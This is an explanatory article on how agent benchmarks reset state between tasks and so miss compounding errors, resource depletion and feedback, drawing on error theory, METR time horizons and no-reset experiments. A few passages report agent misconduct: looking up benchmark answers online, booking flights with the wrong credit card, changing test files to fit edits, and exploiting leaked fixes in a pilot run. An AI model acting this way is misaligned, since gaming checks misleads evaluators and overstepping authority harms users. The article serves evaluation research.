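# Why agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA miss failures that need persistence, resource depletion and feedback

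## What SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA test, and what they reset

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It makes a tool call, such as running a command or clicking a link, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops. The software around the model, called the harness (or sometimes the "scaffold"), supplies the tools, runs the loop and determines how much of the earlier steps the model can still read. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for marking each one. Three benchmarks from 2023 cover much of what people want agents to do on a computer. SWE-bench tests whether agents can repair software, WebArena tests whether they can use websites, and GAIA tests whether they can answer questions that take some research.

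SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA all score an agent one task at a time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers on long tasks, defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, from a defined start to success, failure or time-out. Between episodes, the evaluator resets the conversation, the files, any memory and the environment, so the next task begins from a clean state. The benchmark score is the share of successful episodes. Because of the resets, no agent starts a task in a world that its own earlier work has changed, whereas an agent that runs a shop can fail in March because of what it paid a supplier in January.

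### SWE-bench: an issue, a patch and hidden tests

GitHub is a site where programmers keep and discuss code. Users report bugs or request features in "issues", and developers may answer with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from these records. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

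For each SWE-bench task, the model gets the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the codebase as it stood before the fix (438,000 lines on average). It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs at least one test that failed before the human fix, and typically about fifty more that check whether the rest of the program still works. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The model never sees these tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

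In one SWE-bench task, a user reports that Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. Jimenez and colleagues gave SWE-Llama, a model they had trained to fix such issues, the report and the files that the human developer had edited. The model found the right function but wrote the new code as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first. The model got no credit for the task because its code failed a hidden test that builds the documentation with the setting off.

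The 2023 SWE-bench baselines read a selection of files and wrote a single patch, with no feedback loop. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Later agents included SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line for editing the code, so it can run programs and read the errors before it submits. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) ran SWE-agent and other harnesses under common conditions.

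In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on that set rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on it because of faulty tests and leaked answers, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI had found some leakage there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete official fix from memory.

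### WebArena: a small private internet

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built their own websites from open-source software and filled them with data from real ones. The sites are a shop with about 90,000 products, a forum modelled on Reddit, a GitLab site for shared code, and the back office of an online store. The agent can also use a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and a copy of English Wikipedia. It starts out logged in as a user with a history, such as a shopper with more than 35 orders from two years.

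WebArena has 812 tasks, which are variations on 241 templates. At every step, the agent receives the address and content of the current page and a list of open tabs. The content can be raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact list of the page's elements. The agent can click, type, scroll, switch tabs, go to an address, or stop and give an answer. In the original experiments, a run ended after at most 30 steps, or sooner if the agent kept repeating itself or issued three invalid actions in a row.

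WebArena's grading depends on the kind of task. If the user asks for information ("When was the last time I bought shampoo"), the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference, using GPT-4 as a judge where wording can vary. If the user asks for an action, a small program inspects the site afterwards. For example, one task is to post a question about whether one needs a car in New York. The agent has to find the forum, pick a suitable section, open the form, write the post and submit it. The grade depends only on whether the latest post's address is in the "nyc" section and its text contains "a car in NYC". The sites change only in response to the agent's actions, so nobody on the forum ever replies to the post.

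The post disappears when the evaluator resets the site. Each site runs in a Docker container, a sealed package of software and data, and the evaluator can delete the used container and start a fresh one from the original image in a few seconds to a minute. Zhou and colleagues point out that many tasks only read from the sites and don't need a reset. If an evaluator skipped the reset after a task that writes to a site, the changes would remain. Because the reference answers are based on the initial state, those changes would add noise to the score, which isn't meant to measure them.

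At launch, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks, while five graduate students in computer science completed 78.24% of a sample of 170. *WebATLAS* (2025), a later paper on web agents, takes the students' score as a sign that many of the tasks are impossible, and instead uses WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks with stricter quality control. That inference is shaky, because the original researchers attributed half of the students' failures to misread requests and incomplete answers or actions, and the rest to attempts that were further off. The smaller, cleaner set may well be a better test, but the students' score doesn't show how many of the original tasks are broken.

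### GAIA: one question, one short answer

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) departs from the trend of making benchmarks ever harder for people. Its 466 questions are easy to understand but tedious to answer. Some come with a file, such as a spreadsheet or a recording. The agent may use whatever tools its harness offers, typically a browser, a code interpreter and a file reader. The questions fall into three levels, from ones the question-writers answered in at most about five steps to ones that need long chains of actions and any number of tools.

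A question from GAIA's easiest level asks how many patients actually enrolled in a 2018 trial on *H. pylori* and acne, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) website. The person who wrote the question recorded how they found the answer: search for the NIH, open the site, search for the two conditions, switch to clinical trials, open the result, check the dates, open the table view, and read the number. This took eight steps (the step limits for each level are loose) and eight minutes, and the answer is 90. The grader compares the agent's final answer with that number, allowing only for differences in format. It doesn't grade the route, because several routes can lead to the same answer and the designers saw no simple way to grade them.

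GAIA's tasks require an agent to read and calculate, but hardly ever to change anything. Mialon and colleagues left out tasks such as posting a comment or booking a meeting because running them on live websites would spam those sites. An agent that worked through all 466 questions without a reset would therefore change almost nothing in the outside world, although its own notes could still accumulate.

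In 2023, people answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly, while GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins answered 15%. The preprint *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists a best result of 64.8% on the 165 public questions, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

### What stays, what runs out and what comes back

Three properties distinguish running a business from these tests. *Persistence* means that what the agent did or wrote earlier remains and affects what happens next. *Resource depletion* means that using money, stock, time or reputation now leaves less for later, and that these can run out. *Feedback* is the environment's response to the agent's actions, which may arrive late and may change what the agent sees next.

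Persistence, resource depletion and feedback don't depend on how long a task is. Chen and colleagues complain that researchers mix up three things: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether information survives from one step or session to another. WebArena's designers call their tasks "long-horizon", but one could make them a hundred times longer and still wipe the sites after each. Persistence also covers more than memory. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, describe newer agent systems built around a lasting workspace of files, calendars and databases. The agent's mistakes last there as well as its notes, so a database it broke stays broken even if the agent has forgotten about it.

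| Benchmark | Persistence | Resource depletion | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Edits last until the agent submits its patch; none between issues | At most a cap on steps or cost, renewed for each issue | Output of commands and of tests the agent runs itself; none in the one-patch baselines of 2023 |
| WebArena | Changes to a site last until the reset; none between tasks | A cap of 30 steps in the original runs, renewed for each task | The next page, straight after each action |
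| GAIA | Notes and findings last until the answer; none between questions | At most a cap on steps or cost, renewed for each question | Search results, web pages and program output |

Within an episode of these benchmarks, an agent can make a mistake, see the result and recover, so the benchmarks are not static. Mialon and colleagues show GPT-4 looking for the colour of an object at the end of the film *Goldfinger*. It searched for the object, read a page, searched again for a parachute, and answered correctly. But the feedback in these tasks comes immediately and only when the agent acts.

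Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, identify this as an assumption built into many agent workflows, and they wrote 100 tasks that break it. Their simulated sites replay scripted events, so emails arrive and share prices move whether or not the agent does anything. On tasks stretched to 40 minutes, a GPT-5.4 agent that slept for set periods between checks cost about ten times as much as the same model with a tool that waits for a change on the page ($4.65 against $0.48), and it completed fewer tasks (56% against 69%). SentinelBench still grades each task separately, however. It records wasted tokens (the units of text in which model use is billed), but an agent that wastes them has no less to spend on its next task.

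Money works the same way in the older benchmarks. In the GAIA results of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, one set-up with Claude Opus 4 cost $1,686 and answered 57.6% of the questions, while another with the cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $122 and answered 64.2%. The difference matters to the evaluator, who pays the bill, but a larger bill doesn't reduce the agent's options. Likewise, a WebArena agent that uses 29 of its 30 steps on a trivial task gets 30 again for the next.

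The effect of missing persistence is easiest to see in code. Jimenez and colleagues read 11 model-written patches and noticed that the models tended to solve exactly the stated problem, with little regard for the project's style or structure. Many of the human patches also improved the structure and prevented later problems. The sample is small and the models date from 2023, so this is weak evidence of how agents write code today. But SWE-bench still gives a quick fix the same score as one that prevents later problems if both pass the tests, because no later task builds on the agent's version of the code.

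### Why designers reset

With a reset before every task, the score is a plain average. Write *xᵢ* = 1 if the agent solves task *i* and 0 if it fails. Over *N* tasks the score is

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N,

and each *xᵢ* depends only on the agent, on task *i* and on chance. Shuffle the tasks and the expected score stays the same. Without resets, *xᵢ* also depends on the state that tasks 1 to *i* − 1 left behind. One early blunder can then cost several marks, two agents no longer face the same task 40, and a failure on task 40 may have little to do with task 40. Someone who wants to know whether a model can fix bugs has every reason to avoid this.

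Zhou and colleagues stress reproducibility as their reason for not using live websites. Changing content and CAPTCHAs would make it hard to compare systems tested months apart. GAIA kept the live web, where a page can change or vanish and take the answer with it. The question-writers therefore often had to specify a date or a version, and the designers still expect the benchmark to decay.

Independent episodes are also easy to repeat because they can run in parallel. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 of them across nine models and nine benchmarks. Using hundreds of virtual machines at a time cut the evaluation from weeks to hours, and the runs cost about $40,000 in total, less than two dollars each. A simulated year of business, like those in Vending-Bench, cannot be split up this way because each month must end before the next can start. Identical starting conditions also let evaluators distinguish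 bad luck from inability. OpenAI, for example, ran its o3 model 64 times on each SWE-bench Verified task to find the ones it did not solve reliably.

Resets remove one source of variation between runs but not differences in harness, prompts and tools, so it is less clear whether they make published scores comparable. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, objects that companies publish coding scores with hardly any detail on these, so two scores for the same benchmark may come from quite different experiments.

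A full reset between tasks keeps an agent from carrying over false memories, but it also keeps the agent from learning from earlier tasks. In one analysis of WebArena, GPT-4 solved every variant of a task for only four of the 61 templates, and Zhou and colleagues suggested giving agents a memory so they could reuse successful strategies. Researchers have since run tasks from SWE-bench Pro and from GAIA2, GAIA's successor, as unbroken sequences to test whether memory helps agents more than it harms them.

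The benchmarks also have better-known faults that are separate from the resets. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed and found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It also got models from three companies to recite details of official fixes that they must have seen in training. Kapoor and colleagues found some agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, and others booking flights with the wrong credit card, a kind of harm that current evaluations rarely penalise. Designers can fix all of these faults with new tasks, better tests and stricter graders while still resetting the environment after each task. For example, a stricter grader would fail the agent that charged the wrong card, but the charge would still be erased before the next customer's episode.

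## Theory: when errors add up, heal or end the run

If an agent charges the wrong card, the cost over a year depends on whether somebody refunds the charge, whether the mistake leads the agent into others, and whether the business can afford it. The simplest model of a long task ignores all of this. It assumes that a job has *n* steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability *p* whatever happened before, and that a single error fails the job. The chance of success is then *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and one that is 99.9% reliable does so about 90% of the time.

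Chen and colleagues call the assumption that errors are independent a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, and they found no general theory to replace it in their survey. Some older results from probability and machine learning show what changes when errors heal, spread or use up a reserve.

### Errors that heal

Most mistakes at work don't end the job, because somebody notices and fixes them. Suppose an agent is always either on course or off course. While on course, it goes wrong with probability *a* = 0.01 at each step. While off course, it gets back with probability *r* = 0.20. If it starts on course, its chance of being on course after *t* steps is

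P(t) = r/(a + r) + [a/(a + r)] × (1 − a − r)ᵗ.

The second term soon vanishes, so the probability settles at 0.20/0.21, about 95%, however long the run. This agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without any error. But an error lasts five steps on average, so the agent is probably free of error at any given step.

The long-run share of time an agent spends off course depends only on the ratio of *a* to *r*. If an agent becomes ten times as careful while its errors become ten times as hard to undo, that share stays the same. *r* depends partly on the environment. A coding agent can restore yesterday's version of a file, but an agent that has paid the wrong supplier has to ask for the money back. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deletes a database's backup before it has finished moving the data, so nothing is left to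 restore when the move fails. In another example, an agent builds a table that wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis that uses the table comes out too high, even if the agent makes no further mistakes. A false rule in an agent's memory can distort its later decisions in the same way.

Short tests with resets can't separate frequent errors that heal from rare errors that last. Compare the agent above with one that goes wrong on only 0.44% of steps but never gets back:

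| Agent | On course after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs on 1% of steps, recovers with probability 20% per step | 95.7% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Errs on 0.44% of steps, never recovers | 95.7% | 64% | 1.2% |

An evaluator who resets the environment every ten steps would give these two agents the same score. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to let runs continue after the first error.

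### Errors that change what the agent faces next

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, asked how well the copy performs if it is nearly perfect in the situations on record. Let ε be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert visited, let the task last *T* steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Writing *J* for the expected total cost, they proved that

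J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

In ordinary prediction, such as labelling photographs, a mistake on one item has no effect on the next, so the number of extra errors grows only in proportion to *T*. A learner that acts can get into situations the expert never did. If its car drifts onto the verge and the expert's never did, the recordings contain no example of how to get back, and in the worst case the learner goes wrong at every step from then on. The first error can happen at any of *T* steps and can spoil up to *T* steps, so the number of extra errors can grow in proportion to *T*².

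For example, a learner that errs on 0.1% of steps and cannot recover spends an average of 4.9 steps off course in a run of 100 steps and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the run nearly quadruples the time off course. If the learner has a 20% chance of recovering at each step, the averages are 0.5 and 1.0, so the time off course only doubles. Ross and Bagnell proposed training methods that gradually pass control from the expert to the learner, so that the learner gets practice in situations that its own actions create. They tried these methods on a racing game and on Mario Bros.

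The squared cost is a worst case for learners that only copy. Developers now also train agents by reinforcement learning, on the results of the agents' own actions, so the bound does not predict how today's agents will do. It applies more directly to evaluation. SWE-bench starts each task from a codebase that human developers have kept in order, and WebArena starts from a shop as its designers filled it. A good score from those starting points is weak evidence of how an agent would do in a codebase to which it has already added 200 patches.

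### Losses that use up a reserve

In the models so far, an agent that goes wrong can at least keep acting. A business that runs out of money can't. Probability theorists call the standard model of this gambler's ruin. An agent starts with *k* units of money, and each decision gains one unit with probability 0.55 or loses one with probability 0.45. At zero it has to stop. Let R(k) be the chance that it ever reaches zero. One decision later it holds either *k* + 1 or *k* − 1 units, so

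R(k) = 0.55 × R(k + 1) + 0.45 × R(k − 1), with R(0) = 1.

The solution that falls towards zero as the reserve grows is R(k) = (0.45/0.55)ᵏ. An agent that starts with 10 units eventually runs out about 13% of the time, and one that starts with 3 runs out about 55% of the time. In both cases, each decision has a 55% chance of success and gains a tenth of a unit on average, so an evaluator who refilled the reserve before every decision would see no difference.

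Most of these failures come early. About 36% of the agents that start with 3 units go broke within 20 decisions, roughly two thirds of those that ever will. Larger stakes also raise the risk of ruin. If an agent with 10 units stakes two at a time instead of one, it is only five losses from zero, and its risk of ruin rises from 13% to 37%. Its average gain per decision also doubles, so a benchmark that averaged profit over separate decisions would rank it above one that stakes single units.

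In practice, the odds and stakes can change as the reserve shrinks. A shop that runs low on cash may have to buy in smaller lots at higher prices, which makes a profitable month less likely. A sensible agent may also notice that its reserve is shrinking and cut its stakes. Some agents in simulated companies have gone bankrupt, but we can't predict how often this will happen from gambler's ruin alone.

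### The case for per-step reliability

A simpler view is that agents fail long tasks because they make too many errors, and that better models will make fewer. Gambler's ruin partly supports this view. If the agent with 3 units wins 60% of its decisions instead of 55%, its risk of ruin falls from 55% to 30%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put the argument into a formula. If success over *n* steps is *pⁿ*, then the longest task that an agent can complete with probability *s* is

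H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that is 99% reliable per step can complete a 69-step task about half the time, and at 99.9% it can complete a 693-step task equally often. So a gain of less than one percentage point on a short test multiplies the feasible length by ten. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only to illustrate the point, and their own experiments show that accuracy does not stay constant.

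The best evidence that better models can complete longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has an agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage rather than how long the agent runs, since agents usually work several times faster than people.

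In March 2025 the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached two hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, but with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

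The estimated growth rate is more robust than the individual time horizons. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human task times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

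These tasks are more than strings of short ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in the light of earlier attempts. A horizon of a working week therefore shows that agents can cope with the consequences of their own actions for quite a long time, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of the *T²* result.

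Still, METR gives the agent six independent runs at each task, each starting fresh. The agent can run out of tokens or time, but it has no customers to lose or suppliers to pay. Most of the tasks also have clear success criteria. The newest set includes some that call for judgement, and results on those are weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

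### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation for METR's curves. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. With a half-life of *h*, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

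S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If the task doubles in length, the success rate is squared, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model also predicts that an agent will achieve 80% success on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and 99% success on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizon was 15 minutes at 80% success and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise.

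Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at over 20%. Better recovery could explain this, but Ord pointed out that a mixture of stronger and weaker people could too. Ord also listed ways METR's tasks may differ from real work, including lax resource constraints and the absence of other agents.

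By February 2026 Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Ord fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, which lets the rate rise or fall with task length, and the rate fell for every model. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts the curve's shape parameter at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, where 1 would mean a constant rate and lower values mean a faster decline. An agent that has survived the first hours of a long run therefore seems less likely to fail in the later ones. But the curve is much less certain at the high reliability that a business needs. Ord's preferred curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and the data don't show which is right.

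The apparent decline in the failure rate may not happen within any single task. If an agent fails half of its tasks at a rate of 5% a minute and the other half at 0.1% a minute, its average failure rate starts at about 2.6% a minute. After an hour, nearly all the surviving runs are on the easy tasks, and their average failure rate is about 0.3% a minute, although no task has become safer. METR's data contain this kind of variation between tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes.

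Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual horizon curves are compatible with a failure rate that rises during every task, however many tasks one measures. Repeated runs of the same task help show how the rate changes. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the rate falls during a task, and signs that it rises for some of the best models. But this interpretation still assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

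Zhao tested this assumption on a chain of small calculations, each of which uses the previous result. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by 24 more. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. The gap appeared in all four experiments, including one with a second model. On Qwen3-8B, most of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a fresh task, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. These are calculations rather than agent tasks, but they show how resetting a model to a correct state can make it look more reliable than it would be in one continuous run.

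### Models that err more after seeing their own errors

Sinha and colleagues studied another way in which errors can fail to be independent. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

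Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's history, inserting wrong answers at chosen rates. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically count again. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. A model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when its history contains its earlier ones, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

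Self-conditioning is a compounding error in the strict sense, since one mistake raises the chance of the next. The formula for *H* leaves it out, so an agent that self-conditions will fail sooner than the formula predicts from its first-step accuracy. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. GPT-5 added up over 2,100 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, whereas large models without reasoning failed beyond about six.

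Two things may explain why the reasoning models stopped imitating their mistakes. Reinforcement learning may make models aim at the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in front of them. The reasoning models also didn't look back at their earlier answers. Deleting older turns also helped models without reasoning, but that works only if the task doesn't depend on those turns. An agent that runs a shop has to consult its old orders and prices, and a wrong stock count in its files will still mislead it even if it has stopped imitating its mistakes.

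Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in agent benchmarks by reading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household chores) resembled self-conditioning. They admit that these judgments are subjective. An agent that repeats a useless search may be copying its earlier error, or it may be unable to come up with a better search.

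Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks from WebArena and three other environments, which they lengthened step by step. The success rate held up fairly well at first and then dropped abruptly. Independent errors would not easily produce this pattern, because if every added part carried the same independent risk, each would cut the success rate by the same proportion. But the added parts may have differed in difficulty, so the drop alone doesn't prove that earlier errors caused later ones.

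### Which assumptions fail without a reset

Each model in the table reasonably describes some situation, but none fits an agent that keeps the same files, customers and bank account for a year.

| Model | What it assumes | What fails in a persistent environment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, including the formula for *H* | A constant error rate; any error fails the job | Many errors heal, while others make later errors likelier |
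| Recovery | A fixed chance of repair; no lasting harm from time off course | Some harm is permanent, and repairs cost money that may have run out |
| Ross and Bagnell's bound | A fixed number of steps; a limit on what each can cost | One step can end the run and forfeit everything after it |
| Gambler's ruin | Fixed odds and stakes, whatever remains in reserve | A shrinking reserve can worsen the odds, and the agent can change its stakes |
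| METR's time horizon | Separate tasks, each with a fresh start and a definite end | Earlier work changes later tasks, and a business has no final task |
| Half-life | The same risk in every minute of human work; success in every subtask | Risk depends on what the agent has already done, and a business can survive many failed subtasks |

Using the half-life model to extend an agent's horizon to a whole business can be misleading. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 working hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 half-lives, so its chance of getting through the year would be 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in a trillion. Ord makes no such forecast, and it would be absurd, since companies whose staff make mistakes every week get through the year by refunding customers, correcting invoices and reordering stock. The same calculation overestimates the chances of an agent that completes every task but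 accepts a slightly bad price each time, because that agent runs out of money without ever failing a subtask.

Supporters of the reliability view can reply that better models will also notice and repair more of their errors, which would raise *r* as well as lower *a*. This is plausible, and the reasoning models' immunity to self-conditioning supports it, but a score from clean starts is only indirect evidence. A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a reset and compare the results.

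## Experiments that run the same tasks without a reset

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's v4 Pro on the same tasks twice, once with a fresh session for every task and once in long sessions of up to 20 or 40 tasks. The graders were also the same, so the difference in score measures the effect of what the agent carried over from earlier tasks.

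### Up to 40 tasks in one session

GAIA2 tests personal assistants on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. The agent looks something up in Search tasks and changes something on the phone in Execution tasks. A sequence of such tasks is fair only if doing one correctly never makes a later one impossible. Froger and colleagues could therefore use all 160 Search tasks but only 95 of the 160 Execution tasks, which they arranged in 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks. They reset nothing within a sequence, so the agent keeps its conversation, notes and files, and the phone stays as the agent left it, including any damage.

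The SWE-bench Pro experiment uses 420 issues from 11 software projects, up to 40 per project, in the order of each project's history. The agent keeps its conversation and its own folder, but the evaluator restores the official version of the code before each issue, so a bad patch can't break the next one. Earlier work can do harm only through what the agent remembers or has saved in its folder.

Each model attempted the GAIA2 tasks five times and the SWE-bench Pro tasks three times in each mode. The table gives the average success rate and the share of tasks the model solved in every run (pass^k, with *k* = 5 or 3), both in per cent.

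| Tasks | Model | Average, separate → in sequence | Solved in every run, separate → in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 Search | Opus 4.6 | 87.6 → 86.2 | 70.0 → 68.8 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 90.2 → 92.1 | 76.2 → 81.2 |
| | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 → 76.0 | 58.8 → 42.5 |
| GAIA2 Execution | Opus 4.6 | 83.2 → 80.2 | 67.4 → 61.1 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 70.9 → 68.2 | 47.4 → 33.7 |
| | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 70.1 → 63.8 | 38.9 → 30.5 |
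| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | 51.0 → 50.2 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 53.8 → 53.6 | 44.5 → 36.9 |
| | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4 → 44.3 | 41.2 → 30.5 |

Without resets, DeepSeek v4 Pro lost an average of 5.9 percentage points across the three sets of tasks, Opus 4.6 lost 1.7 and GPT-5.4 lost 0.3. Only DeepSeek's losses on the two sets other than Execution are statistically distinguishable from zero. With resets, the three models scored within 3.4 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, so the usual test gave little indication that DeepSeek would do worse without resets.

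Without resets, the share of tasks solved in every run fell in eight of the nine pairings of model and task set. An agent that averages 70% may solve the same 70% of tasks every time, or it may solve each task 70% of the time, in which case it solves only about 17% of them in all five runs (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Removing resets moved the models towards the second pattern. GPT-5.4's average on the Execution tasks fell by 2.7 points, but the share it solved in every run fell by 13.7 points. The share of tasks solved at least once hardly changed, so few tasks became impossible. Froger and colleagues give no margins of error for these consistency figures, so the general direction is more trustworthy than any single figure.

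### A contacts script that stops at 130

All three models did less work per task in the long sessions. They produced 20% to 60% less text, and on GAIA2 this reduction began with the second task, long before the history became too long to handle easily. On SWE-bench Pro they looked at about a quarter to a third fewer files, because they had already explored the project in earlier tasks. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did less work without a measurable loss of accuracy. DeepSeek v4 Pro reduced its work the most and made broad edits early. It also changed existing test files to fit its edits 542 times, compared with 56 times in separate sessions.

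On GAIA2, the models increasingly wrote small programs to handle the phone's data and saved them for later. In one sequence, an agent needed to search the user's contacts, which it could fetch only ten at a time. It wrote a script that collected them page by page and stopped at 130. The agent reused this script in later tasks. If the address book holds more than 130 people, such a script leaves out the rest without warning the agent. A more careful script by Opus 4.6 read the total number of contacts from each reply and kept going until it had them all.

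Froger and colleagues found 1,574 runs in which agents used scripts to page through records in this way. Agents succeeded in 77.2% of runs when their scripts had a fixed limit and 86.7% when their scripts checked for completeness. This 9.5-point gap is observational and pools all models and tasks without adjustment. A weaker model may write more careless scripts and also fail more often for other reasons. To measure the harm done by the script itself, an experimenter would have to randomly assign one kind of script to each run.

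An agent can also carry over a way of cheating. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from the results, a configuration error left the official fixes readable in the project's hidden history. Agents in long sessions discovered the error during the early tasks and solved everything from the third task on. Agents in separate sessions never exploited it, because each reset erased what they had found.

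### Larger windows and earlier summaries

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which was 200,000 tokens in these experiments. When a session nears the limit, the harness replaces the older history with a summary, a step called compaction. Agents might do worse in long sessions simply because the summaries leave out something important.

To test the effect of lost information, Froger and colleagues gave the models a million-token context window on SWE-bench Pro, enough to keep nearly the whole history word for word. All three models did worse than with the smaller window, and they fell below their separate-session scores by 4.3 points (GPT-5.4), 7.1 points (Opus 4.6) and 15.1 points (DeepSeek v4 Pro). Lost information therefore can't be the main problem.

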